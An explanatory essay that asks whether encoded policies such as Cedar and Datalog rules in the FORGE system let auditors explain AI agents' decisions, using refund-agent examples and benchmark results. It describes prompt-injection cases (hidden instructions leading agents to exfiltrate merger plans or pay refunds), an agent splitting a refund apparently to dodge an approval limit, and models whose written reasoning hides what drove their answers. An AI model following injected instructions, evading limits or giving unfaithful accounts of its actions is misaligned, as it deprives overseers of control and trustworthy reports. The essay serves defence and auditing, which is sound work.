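# Can Machine-Readable Policies Make the Decisions of AI Agents Explainable and Reviewable to Auditors?

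## The claim and the argument behind it

Policy as code is the practice of writing an organisation's rules in a formal language so that a program can check them automatically. It grew out of infrastructure as code, a movement of about a decade ago. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* recounts how engineers stopped configuring servers by hand and instead described the desired state in files that software then applied. In 2026 technology companies began to sell the same idea as a way to govern AI agents, and many also promise that auditors will be able to explain and review what the agents decide.

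### Agents, policies and auditors

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts by calling tools. The model produces only text. When that text contains a request to an outside program, the software around the model runs the program. The request and its arguments are called a tool call. To pay a refund, for example, an agent might call a refund tool with an order number and an amount as arguments. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments among the things agents do through tool calls. Chatbots and agents differ by degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, sets the practical threshold at three autonomous tool calls, which the system must make reliably when given a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.

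A written policy is a rule in ordinary language. An encoded policy is the same rule, or an attempt at it, in a formal language that a program can evaluate. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows an example of both. The written policy allows only the user John to process refunds, with a limit of "$500 or less". In Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, this becomes a `permit` statement that names the refund tool and requires that the username equal "John" and that `context.input.amount < 500`.

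A policy engine is a program that evaluates a proposed action against an encoded policy and returns a verdict, either allow or deny. One such engine is Open Policy Agent, which evaluates rules written in the Rego language against structured data and returns a decision to the system that requested it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The data consist of facts, which are statements the engine treats as true, such as "the carrier delivered order 17 on 3 March". The rules test predicates, which are properties or relations such as "approved" or "misused".

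Some similar-looking products don't use encoded policies. In Google's, for example, compliance staff write rules in plain language and a language model judges each tool call against them. A Google engineer warns in Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) that the verdicts "may vary" because the model is probabilistic. An encoded policy gives the same verdict every time for the same rule and facts, which is much of its appeal to auditors.

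An auditor uses evidence to check whether an organisation's conduct met a stated standard. Some auditors are employees, and TechTarget compares an internal AI audit team to a finance department's internal auditors, who review the books and help the firm prepare for external audits. External auditors come from outside the organisation, as do a regulator's inspectors, who have legal powers. Farley and Lansang (2025) sort AI auditors slightly differently, into internal, third-party and external. An employee can ask the engineer who built the agent, but an outsider depends far more on the audit record, the stored evidence from which someone can reconstruct and check what the agent did.

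According to Nian and colleagues, an agent's auditor has to find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) structure this task as an ordinary assurance engagement, like an accountant's check of a company's statement. A particular version of the policy provides the criteria, the agent's actions over a given period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence.

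### Who makes the claim

The plainest version of the claim comes from Kyndryl (2026), a vendor that runs IT infrastructure for thousands of customers. In a press release of 11 February, it announced a "policy as code" capability for AI agents, which translates a customer's organisational rules, regulatory requirements and operational controls into "machine-readable policies" that govern how the agents execute. Kyndryl says that it designs the agents' actions to "remain explainable, reviewable" and aligned with the customer's requirements. It also lists as a feature that each "agent action and decision is logged and explainable". In a question-and-answer piece, *How AI sees more clearly with policy as code*, the company's data science and AI consulting lead, Patrick Gormley, credits the method with "consistent policy interpretations" and "traceable, explainable reasoning".

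Neither text defines "explainable" or reports a trial with auditors. Gormley's word "reasoning" is also ambiguous. It could mean the steps from a rule to a verdict, or it could mean whatever happened in the language model before the agent acted, which is much more for a company to promise to explain.

About three weeks after Kyndryl's announcement, AWS opened a comparable product to all customers (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A post on AWS's security blog, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, shows a Cedar rule about bulk discounts and comments, "Auditors without a technical background can understand this policy". *ToolGuardian* (2026), an academic paper that describes a security layer between agents and their tools, makes a more careful version of the claim. It compares policies in formal logic with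 policies that a language model interprets. It credits the logical version with "audit-friendly explanations derived directly from rule satisfaction" and rates the language model's decisions as less directly auditable.

Safety researchers have asked for a similar outcome without tying it to this method. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of the companion's ten principles, auditability, is that an agent's decisions and actions "must remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after execution. To make this possible, the report calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.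 A separate principle, legibility, addresses opaque reasoning. The auditability principle covers logging, protection against tampering and reconstruction after an incident, and does not claim that encoded rules would suffice.

Others treat the question as open. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit company, began a project in September 2026 to find out whether existing machine-readable vocabularies can express rules that matter to businesses. Its example is purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose it collected them for. In *Machine-readable governance*, the ODI also asks whether static rules still suit agents that move between files, databases and code in seconds.

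### A refund agent and three questions

Suppose that an online shop lets an agent answer customers' messages and pay refunds. The shop's written policy has four clauses:

- (a) Customers must request a refund within 30 days.
- (b) A refund above 200 euros needs a manager's prior approval.
- (c) The shop does not refund goods that show signs of misuse.
- (d) The shop may make a reasonable exception for hardship.

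Order 17 is a pair of 180-euro headphones that the carrier delivered on 3 March. On 20 March the customer writes that they hurt her ears and that she wants her money back. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and calls the refund tool. The policy engine checks the call and returns "allow", and the shop pays. In June an auditor picks this refund out of the log and asks why the agent issued it.

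She may be asking why the agent chose to pay when it could have offered an exchange, why the rules allowed the payment, or whether the shop should have those rules.

A language model produced the choice, influenced by the customer's message, the shop's instructions, any documents the agent had read, and the model's training. The agent can give a reason, such as that the customer wrote within the return period. But that reason is more text from the same model, and it is a faithful explanation only if it describes what actually produced the action.

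One can say why the rules allowed the payment without mentioning the model. Seventeen days had passed, fewer than 30. The amount was below 200 euros, so no manager had to approve it, and nothing in the engine's data marked the headphones as misused. Such a chain from rules and facts to a verdict is a derivation. It provides a justification, which shows that the action was permissible regardless of what produced it.

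The two answers can differ completely. If the agent had paid because of a hidden instruction in the customer's message to pay at once, the derivation for order 17 would be the same, line for line. Google's example of such an attack, as Help Net Security describes it, is a planning document with hidden instructions for an agent to delete a folder of drafts.

A correct derivation does not show that the rule itself is good. Suppose a customer spends a month in hospital and asks for a refund on day 31. An engine that holds only clause (a) denies the request, and its derivation contains no errors. But the derivation does not help the shop's managers defend holding a hospital patient to 30 days, or help a legislator decide whether a shop should.

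### The argument

Kyndryl and AWS assert their claims without setting out the reasoning in full. An argument that would support them needs five premises:

- **Premise 1.** To explain why the rules allowed an action is to explain the decision.
- **Premise 2.** The record is complete and trustworthy.
- **Premise 3.** The auditor can understand the encoded policy and the record.
- **Premise 4.** The encoded policy matches the written policy.
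- **Premise 5.** The facts that the policy engine receives settle every term that the rule uses.
- **Conclusion.** The auditor can explain and review the agent's decision.

For a decision to be reviewable in the sense used in the conclusion, an outsider must be able to reconstruct it, check it against a stated rule and dispute it. Premise 1 is a claim about what counts as an explanation. The other four premises are largely factual, and they may hold for some shops' agents but not others.

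Premise 1 justifies the step from "the auditor knows why the rules allowed the refund" to "the auditor can explain the decision". Someone who accepts it is probably thinking of a human clerk. An auditor reviewing a clerk's payment asks whether the clerk had authority and followed procedure, and seldom asks what the clerk was thinking. Someone who rejects the premise will point to the hidden instruction in the customer's message. The derivation is correct in that case, but an auditor who has read it still does not know why the shop paid the refund.

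Premise 2 requires the record to be complete and trustworthy. The record is complete if it contains every relevant action, with the details needed to apply the rule. For order 17, these include the delivery date, the date of the request, the amount, the engine's verdict and the version of the policy in force at the time. For a refund of 250 euros, the record must also show who approved the payment and that the approval came first, because clause (b) requires *prior* approval. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. If a necessary detail is missing, it may be impossible to determine compliance from the record, however long the log is. The record is trustworthy if nobody could have changed it without leaving a trace. A firm can keep logs, as EU law will require for many high-risk AI systems from December 2027, and still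 have a record that is incomplete or untrustworthy.

Premise 3 depends on what "understand" means. It can mean that the auditor can put a rule into her own words, predict its verdict on a new case, or notice a mistake in it, and she might manage the first but not the last. Much also depends on whether she is a programmer or a lawyer. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which presents a format for policies on AI applications, makes it a design requirement that non-programmers can read the policy and that a lawyer can specify behaviour "without learning complex policy languages". The format must also be precise enough to drive automated tools. In its remark about auditors without a technical background, AWS asserts premise 3 for a single rule of 20 short lines. An auditor of a real deployment would have to understand the whole set of rules and the log entries.

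Premise 4 concerns the translation Kyndryl offers to do for its customers. An encoded policy matches a written one if the two allow and forbid the same actions in every case. AWS's refund example fails this test because the written requirement permits a refund of exactly 500 dollars, but the Cedar condition, which tests for less than 500, does not. Sometimes the written rule leaves a gap that the coder must fill. Clause (a) gives customers 30 days without saying whether the period begins at purchase, dispatch or delivery, and a program needs a starting date. Software can also do the translation. AWS's product can use a language model to turn an English sentence into Cedar, and it then runs automated checks for errors such as conditions that no request could meet.

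Premise 5 is about the input to a policy engine, which compares values that somebody or something has already entered. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) says the engine "does not create those fields". The engine can check whether the log contains a human review, but not whether a piece of software meets a requirement written in prose. Clauses (a) and (b) of the shop's policy depend mostly on dates, amounts and approvals, which the shop's systems can store. Clause (c) depends on what counts as "misuse", and clause (d) on what counts as "reasonable" and "hardship". AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises avoiding subjective conditions and replacing "when the amount is reasonable" with a figure such as "less than $10,000".

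A policy that satisfies premise 4 may still not satisfy premise 5. The shop could encode clause (c) perfectly, as a rule that denies a refund for any item marked as misused, but the decision on the headphones would still depend on whoever judges whether a scratch on the left earpiece counts as misuse.

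## How an encoded policy reaches a verdict

Before an agent's refund request results in a payment, a program has to intercept the request, describe it in the terms the rules use, and evaluate the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for FORGE, a research system that enforces policies in Datalog, a logic language from database research. AWS's commercial product follows a similar sequence with Cedar.

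### From a tool call to a list of facts

FORGE runs outside the language model. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it, forming what Palumbo and colleagues call an event graph. FORGE also holds each tool call until the policy engine returns a verdict.

In the running example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a sensitive internal file and then tries to email an outside recipient. The problem is visible in the event graph, which links the attempted email back to both the untrusted document and the sensitive file. The tool's name alone is not enough to identify the problem, because agents often send harmless emails.

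These links show only possible influence. FORGE links each message the model produces to everything in the history that the model received. It links a user's message to the last message the user saw, which Palumbo and colleagues describe as a convention and not a true causal claim. An unnecessary link may lead FORGE to block a harmless action, while a missing link could let a harmful one through. An auditor can learn from the graph what the model had received before it tried to send the email, but not which part led it to do so. Palumbo and colleagues accept this limit, treating the agent as a black box and not trying to model why it makes a choice.

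When a tool call arrives, FORGE gathers the facts for it. The tool's name and arguments come from the call. The identity and role of whoever the agent is acting for come from credentials that the policy engine verifies. The history comes from the event graph, and FORGE delays the verdict until the engine's copy of the graph includes every event that led to the call. Company records can add other facts, such as which files are sensitive or who is a manager.

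For a refund of 240 euros on order 31, one fact might be `Refund(r1, 31, 240)`. `Refund` is the predicate, `r1` labels this tool call, 31 is the order, and 240 is the amount.

### Rules, absences and defaults

A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right. The sign `:-` between them means "if", and commas mean "and". In the email example, FORGE needs to know whether an event is tainted, meaning that untrusted input may have influenced it. Two rules define this:

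```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or if it depends on another tainted event. The second rule is recursive, so the engine applies it repeatedly. Taint passes from the vendor's document to whatever the model wrote after reading it, and then to the email, however many steps lie in between. A similar pair of rules tracks sensitive data. A final rule denies any email that is both tainted and sensitive if it is addressed to an outside recipient.

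The engine treats a statement as false unless it receives or derives that statement. This convention, called the closed-world assumption, lets a rule test for an absence. For example, `not Approved(a)` is true whenever the engine cannot derive `Approved(a)`. FORGE's version of Datalog forbids circular rules in which a predicate depends on its own absence. With this restriction, evaluation always ends in a single result.

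For any action `a`, the engine may derive `Deny(a)`, `Allow(a)`, both or neither. If it derives `Deny(a)`, FORGE blocks the action, even if the engine also derives `Allow(a)`. If it derives only `Allow(a)`, FORGE releases the action. If it derives neither, FORGE applies a default that the organisation chose in advance. According to AWS, a matching `forbid` policy in Cedar also overrides any `permit` policy, but Cedar has a fixed default of denying requests that match no policy.

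### A 240-euro refund, worked by hand

Clause (b) of the shop's policy requires a manager's prior approval for a refund above 200 euros. In Datalog, it might look like this:

```
Approved(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount),
               Approval(e, order, amount, person),
               Manager(person), DependsOn(a, e).

Allow(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount), amount <= 200.
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount), amount > 200, Approved(a).
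Deny(a)  :- Refund(a, order, amount), amount > 200, not Approved(a).
```

Under the top rule, a refund counts as approved if a manager approved the same amount for the same order and that approval, `e`, comes before the refund in the event graph. The remaining rules allow refunds of up to 200 euros, allow larger ones with approval and deny larger ones without it. Clauses (a) and (c) would add denial rules.

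Suppose that order 31 is a coffee machine, and the agent tries to refund its price of 240 euros without asking anyone. The engine reaches its verdict in four steps:

1. The tool call supplies the fact `Refund(r1, 31, 240)`.
2. 240 is greater than 200.
3. The engine has no approval for order 31, so it cannot derive `Approved(r1)`. Under the closed-world assumption, `not Approved(r1)` is true.
4. All the conditions of the denial rule hold, so the engine derives `Deny(r1)`.

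FORGE blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. The agent then asks for approval through another tool, and a manager called Weber grants it. When the agent calls the refund tool again, the engine has these facts:

```
Refund(r2, 31, 240).
Approval(e9, 31, 240, weber).
Manager(weber).
DependsOn(r2, e9).
```

The derivation now runs differently:

1. Weber is a manager, she approved 240 euros for order 31, and her approval came before the refund. The engine derives `Approved(r2)`.
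2. 240 is greater than 200 and `Approved(r2)` is true, so the engine derives `Allow(r2)`.
3. The denial rule requires `not Approved(r2)`, which is false. The engine derives no denial, and FORGE releases the payment.

An auditor can check each line of the derivation. She can compare the amount with the payment records, look up whether Weber was a manager on that date, and read the approval. If the staff list was out of date, she can dispute the verdict by pointing to one fact. But the derivation does not show whether Weber looked at the case before approving it.

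The denial is harder to check than the approval because it depends on a missing fact. The engine would also have failed to derive `Approved(r1)` if Weber had approved the refund by phone, or if someone had entered her approval under order 13.

The written clause also leaves open what counts as approval. In a policy for an airline's agent, Palumbo and colleagues accept a customer's confirmation from anywhere in the relevant conversation history and do not tie it to a particular reservation. Their stricter policy for a group of agents that query a drug database requires a new approval for each agent session. An auditor who finds the word "approved" in a log needs to know which definition the policy used.

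### Denials without a derivation

If the shop deleted the denial rule and set the default to deny, every refund would get the same verdict as before, but the engine would no longer have a derivation for blocking the first coffee machine refund. The log could show only that no rule had allowed it. A misspelt tool name would produce the same entry. So would an empty set of rules, at least in AWS's product, where an engine with no policies denies everything. Likewise, with a default of "allow", an action may go ahead only because nobody wrote a rule against it.

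A program can explain a default denial by working backwards from the rules that would have allowed the action. For the coffee machine refund, the rule for small refunds fails because 240 is more than 200, and the rule for large refunds fails because there is no approval.

The same search can show what would have to change for a refund to be allowed. The program lists the failed conditions of each `Allow` rule and looks for the smallest set of new or altered facts that would satisfy one of these rules. It then runs the engine again with those facts to check that no denial rule applies. In this case, the refund would be allowed if a manager approved it or if the amount dropped to 200 euros. The program's designer also has to specify which facts can change. Otherwise, when a customer has missed the 30-day deadline, the program might propose a later delivery date as the solution.

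*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for groups of agents that computes part of such an answer. For each violation, the guard reports a "minimal witness", the set of predicates that caused the violation. If an agent tries to publish a secret access key, for example, the witness contains two predicates: the content is sensitive, and the action would make it public. Making either one false would remove the violation, so the agent can delete the key and try again. However, a language model judges whether each predicate is true.

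Such an answer can also expose a weakness in the rules. An agent that learns about the 200-euro limit could refund 200 euros in one call and 40 in another, and the rules above would allow both. One of FORGE's policies for a coding agent adds up the sizes of all edits that a security scanner has not yet checked, and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000 lines. The shop could catch split refunds by adding up the refunds on each order in the same way.

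### What FORGE guarantees and how it performed

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies never executes, provided two conditions hold. The first, which they call complete mediation, is that FORGE intercepts every action the policy covers before it takes effect. The second, faithful observation, is that the facts correctly describe the events, links and identities the policy uses. They also assume that the encoded policy expresses what its owner intended, whether a person wrote it in Datalog or a language model translated it from prose.

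Some actions can bypass interception. FORGE, for example, does not cover raw network connections that an agent's code opens directly. AWS enforces policies only on tool traffic that passes through its Gateway, a service between the agent and its tools. If the shop's agent could also reach the bank by another route, the engine would return no verdict on payments sent that way, and a log of verdicts would not include them.

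The facts can also be wrong. In one FORGE policy, a tool result containing the word "approved" counts as a vice-president's approval. This works because the system records no such result when the vice-president refuses, but a reply of "not approved" would contain the same word. AWS lets customers run code that adds information to a request before Cedar evaluates it, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article. The shop could use such code to look up approvals in its own database instead of trusting the agent's claim that a manager had agreed, but the verdict would then depend on whether the code found the right record.

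In the smallest of Palumbo and colleagues' tests of FORGE, an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini had instructions not to leak data, but a document contained a false claim that a compliance audit required the agent to send out top-secret merger plans. Without FORGE, the agent emailed the plans to the attacker in all five trials. FORGE prevented this in every trial under each of three policy configurations, and the agent still completed its legitimate task every time.

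The drug database test resembles clause (b) because agents needed approval before querying the database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved queries over 15 trials. FORGE blocked 40 attempts and let no unapproved queries through, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. They answered the research question correctly in all 15 trials either way, but the average time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE.

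The test closest to the refund agent's work used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 164 airline and retail tasks, four times with FORGE and four times without. The agents received the policy as text in both conditions. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini's success rate on airline tasks fell slightly. FORGE blocked 246 tool calls, 42 of them over whether a flight reservation was eligible for cancellation and 24 over where a retail refund should go. It blocked at least one call in 199 trials, and the agents still completed the task in 160 of them. The median check took less than a millisecond.

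The trials without FORGE show why an auditor needs more than the outcome. τ²-Bench grades retail tasks mainly by the final state of the database. In 17 retail trials, agents looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. However, FORGE's Datalog policies omit a rule in the written policies that limits the agent to one tool call at a time. Agents broke this rule in about a third of the airline turns in which they called tools, with or without FORGE.

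Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions. Their agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs with this defence alone, and in 0.9% when FORGE also enforced a policy. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Most of the attacks that still counted as successes were attempts that FORGE had in fact blocked. In the other ten, out of 4,745 attacked runs, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which FORGE didn't check because it required no tool call.

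### Replaying a decision and proving a property

If an auditor has the facts for order 31 and the version of the policy that applied, she can run the engine again and compare the verdicts. Palumbo and colleagues replayed 998 recorded requests this way, though their aim was to measure speed. A replay checks one past decision at a time, but if the policy is written in a logic language, an auditor may also be able to prove that a property holds for every request an agent could make.

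To do this, she uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The details of the request, such as the amount and the order number, become variables. For clause (b), the auditor uses the solver to search for a counterexample, which would be a refund above 200 euros that has no approval but that the policy allows. One `Allow` rule requires an amount of 200 euros or less and the other requires approval, so a counterexample can't satisfy either rule. There is no other way to derive `Allow`, so if the default is to deny, no counterexample exists for any amount or order, which even a thousand test cases could not establish. If the coder had typed 2,000 instead of 200 throughout, the solver would have found a counterexample, such as an unapproved refund of 201 euros.

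The proof covers only single refunds, because that is what the auditor asked about. It does not rule out separate payments of 200 and 40 euros. To find that loophole, she would have to ask about sequences of calls.

Cedar's restrictions make such analysis easier. Its policies have no loops or side effects, and evaluation order does not affect the result, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, another AWS repost. AWS's automated checks on Cedar policies translated from English also flag those that are too permissive or too restrictive. Similar checks exist for Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues note that they are not always complete for fully recursive policies.

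Cedar's simplicity also limits which rules it can express. Plain Cedar cannot refer to what happened earlier in a session, so the shop would have to include Weber's approval in the refund request. AWS also supports Dogwood, an open-source, Cedar-compatible language whose rules can use the session's history.

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, is closer to Datalog and adapts it to nested data. Unlike Cedar, it lets the policy writer decide how permissions and prohibitions combine, so an auditor must read the policy to find out whether a prohibition overrides a permission. Policy writers often include a line that makes denial the default.

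### Structured documents and prompts

Some machine-readable policies resemble forms more than programs. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes a document in JSON, a common data format, to accompany an agent. Each rule specifies who may do what to which resource, under what condition, and whether to allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person. The card also lists the evidence that the agent must record and how long the organisation must keep it, so an auditor knows what to expect to find. Mavračić proposes that auditors replay logged events against the card.

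However, a program has to interpret the rule's condition to replay a decision, and the card's format accepts any text as a condition. The accompanying validator checks details such as dates, identifiers and whether the effect is one of the three permitted. Mavračić leaves translation into executable languages such as Rego and Cedar to future work, and reports no measurements of how well the cards work.

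His example for a bank shows what can go wrong. One rule allows payments of up to 2,000 to known recipients if several checks succeed. Another escalates payments that have a high risk score, a mismatched location or certain other warning signs, and a third denies payments that fail basic checks. None of these covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a known recipient, and a payment of 500 with a mismatched location can satisfy both the allow rule and the escalation rule. A solver could find both problems if the conditions were in a logic language, but the checks Mavračić lists for the validator would not find them.

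A policy can also be written as instructions to a language model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Gauri Kholkar and Ratinder Ahuja, presents a method for building a tree of rules from an organisation's design documents, with links to the rules' sources. The method then turns the tree into prompts for a model that monitors the agent as it runs. An auditor can trace a rule back to the document it came from and read the reason the system records for each verdict.

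She cannot derive the verdict from the rule, though. As with Google's product, the verdict may vary from run to run, and a solver cannot prove how the model would treat every possible request, because it has no logical rules to work from. The recorded reason is also generated text, so it raises the same doubts about faithfulness as an agent's account of its own action. But the model can apply a rule about "misuse" directly to a customer's description of a scratch, which a Datalog engine cannot do.

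### Limits and procedures

Clause (b) sets a limit. It forbids certain refunds but lets the agent decide whether to offer any other refund, what to read first and how to reply. A limit can also restrict when an agent may act. FORGE's retail policy, for example, requires an agent to look up an order before changing it. The agent still chooses its own steps within these limits, whereas an encoded procedure specifies each step.

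*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing such procedures. A NormCode plan divides a task into numbered steps and specifies the inputs to each one. Each step receives only those inputs, and the software logs them and the step's output. The plan also separates steps in which a language model exercises judgement from steps that only select, combine or pass on data. These data-handling steps always give the same output for the same input.

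The refund agent's plan might first have a language model summarise the customer's reason. Later steps would fetch the order, count the days since delivery, check the conditions and issue the refund. If only the summarising step receives the customer's message, a hidden instruction to pay at once cannot reach the payment step directly, though it could still distort the summary. An auditor could therefore learn more about what produced the payment from the log than from a derivation from clause (b), but the log would not explain how the model got from the message to the summary.

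Guan and colleagues support their approach with two demonstrations of their own. In the first, a plan of about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits without an error. The plan produced ordinary program code that did the addition, so the test provides little evidence about steps that require judgement. The second used NormCode's compiler, which converts plain-language instructions into executable plans. They wrote the compiler itself as a plan of about 50 steps and ran it successfully.

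They caution that compilation "validates structure, not intent", so a plan can run exactly as its author wrote it and still be the wrong plan. They acknowledge that a ten-line script can grow into a 30-line plan. For the shop, the loss of flexibility may be a greater drawback. A customer could exchange the headphones and get a refund for the case only if a plan's author had anticipated that request.

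## What it means to explain an agent's action

According to premise 1, explaining why the rules allowed an action explains the decision to take it. The headphones refund is a weak test of this premise because paying was the obvious thing to do, so a more unusual case is a better test.

Order 52 is an office chair that cost 240 euros. The customer complains about it, and the agent calls the refund tool twice within a minute, for 120 euros each time. The shop's coder wrote clause (b) so that the 200-euro limit applies to each payment separately. The engine therefore reaches the same verdict twice:

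```
Refund(r5, 52, 120).   120 <= 200.   Therefore Allow(r5).
Refund(r6, 52, 120).   120 <= 200.   Therefore Allow(r6).
```

Both derivations are complete and correct, and together they fully explain why the engine allowed the payments. But the customer now has 240 euros that no manager approved, and the derivations do not show why the agent split the refund.

Several explanations would fit. The customer may have paid for the chair with two cards, 120 euros on each, so the agent had to refund each card separately. The agent may have read about the 200-euro limit and split the refund to stay under it. The customer's message may have contained a hidden instruction to split the payment in half. Or the agent may have meant to pay 120 euros as compensation for a scratched armrest, lost track of the payment, and made it again.

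The shop would respond differently to each story. If there were two cards, it doesn't need to do anything. If the agent was avoiding the limit, the shop should apply the limit to whole orders and look for other refunds like this one. If the agent followed a hidden instruction, the shop needs better defences against instructions in customers' messages. If the payment was a duplicate, the shop has lost 120 euros to a fault. The derivations are the same in all four cases.

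### Four things called explanation

An auditor who asks for an explanation of order 52 might receive any of four things.

A trace is a record of events in the order they happened. For a refund that an agent paid in two parts, it would include the customer's message, the records the agent looked up, both tool calls, the policy engine's verdicts and the agent's reply. A trace can make some explanations much less likely. If the order record shows that the customer paid with a single card, the agent had no need to split the refund. If the trace contains a blocked request for 240 euros just before the first payment, the auditor will suspect that the agent was avoiding the limit. But this order of events doesn't prove that the block caused the split, because the agent might have split the refund even if the engine had never blocked anything.

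A causal account identifies what would have changed the agent's action had it been different, such as a message, an instruction or a search result. To test whether the 200-euro limit was a cause, the shop could restore everything the model had read before the first payment, remove all mention of the limit, and let the agent continue in a test environment. Because a model's output varies, the shop would have to run the test many times, both with and without the limit. Suppose the agent splits the refund in 17 of 20 runs when it can read about the limit, and in 1 of 20 when it can't. This would show that the limit made a large difference, but not how it led the model to split the refund. The shop would also need the same version of the model and a full copy of its input, which it may no longer have by the time an auditor asks.

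The two derivations are justifications: they show that the payments were permitted, provided that the encoded rule matches the written one.

Finally, the agent can give a rationale, its own stated reason for an action. It might write, "I issued the refund in two parts because you paid with two cards." The auditor can check whether the customer paid with two cards, but even if they did, that may not be why the agent split the refund.

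Of these four, only a causal account explains why the agent split the refund. An auditor has to build that account from the trace, experiments and, with caution, the rationale.

### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Tim Miller, 2019) surveys what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. One of its main findings is that why-questions are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the first. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. A good answer points to a difference between the two and can leave out what they have in common.

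Whether a derivation answers the auditor's question depends on which alternative to the action (the foil) she has in mind. If she asks why the system paid 120 euros instead of blocking the payment, the derivation shows that the amount was below the limit. It doesn't explain why the agent paid instead of offering an exchange, because the rules allowed both.

The auditor wants to know why the agent refunded order 52 in two payments of 120 euros instead of one of 240. If she submits a hypothetical 240-euro refund without approval to the policy engine, the engine will deny it. She then knows that the rules permitted the split refund but not the single one, which is a good reason to suspect that the agent was avoiding the limit. But the rules would treat the two options differently even if the agent had never read about the limit and had split the refund because of the two cards.

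Miller also found that people select one or two of many causes, and that their choice depends on what they want to do with the answer. An engineer and an auditor can therefore explain order 52 differently and both be right. The engineer may point to the sentence in the agent's instructions that mentions the limit, while the auditor may point to the shop's failure to add up refunds on the same order.

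### Feature attribution and traces

Much research on explainable AI concerns systems that make one prediction from one input. A common method, feature attribution, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho et al., 2026) investigates whether this method carries over to agents.

They began with a task that suits attribution, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. The attribution scores showed, for example, that the word "software" pushed a prediction towards IT and "accounting" pushed it away. To measure stability, they altered the inputs slightly and compared the rankings of the most influential words. The rankings had a correlation of 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

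They then collected traces from agents doing 50 airline customer service tasks and 33 web research tasks. GPT-5 read each trace, without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and marked six types of fault. One type was losing track of the state of the task, such as which changes the agent had already made. For example, an agent with this fault might pay 120 euros twice because it forgot the first payment. In the airline tasks, GPT-5 found this fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs that had the fault and 73.5% of those that didn't.

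To compare the two approaches, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each type of fault. They trained a small model to predict success from these values and applied feature attribution to it. Actions that didn't fit the user's goal had the most influence, just ahead of poor state tracking. This result is useful for improving the agent in general, but it doesn't show where a particular run went wrong. The trace can help an auditor find that step.

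The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the attribution method had only six summary values and never the text that the agent read before each step. The results are also correlations, so a fault in a trace need not have caused the outcome. GPT-5 marked faulty tool calls more often in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). Only two of the web research runs succeeded, too few to compare with the failures. The airline figures are also inconsistent, since the fault statistics imply 31 successful runs but the table of results lists 28.

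Still, the distinction matters for order 52. Even with perfect scores for every word in the customer's message, an auditor would need to know which other actions the agent could have taken at that moment. Chaduvula and colleagues also say that attribution for an agent has to explain "why this action now" relative to the alternatives. They recommend giving auditors a packet containing the explanation, the evidence behind it, and a check on its reliability, such as a replay of the run.

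### Can an auditor believe the stated reason?

The easiest evidence to get about order 52 is whatever the agent wrote about it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a firm can store this text with the rest of the trace. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation the agent gives in June for a payment it made in March, because the model can draw on what it has already written when it chooses an action. But researchers have repeatedly found that written reasoning leaves out things that influenced the result.

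In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples. In one test, they reordered the answer options in the examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions. When that answer was wrong, their written reasoning justified it on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the final answer stays the same after such a change, the reasoning probably did not produce it. They found that how often the answer changed varied widely between tasks, and that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of them.

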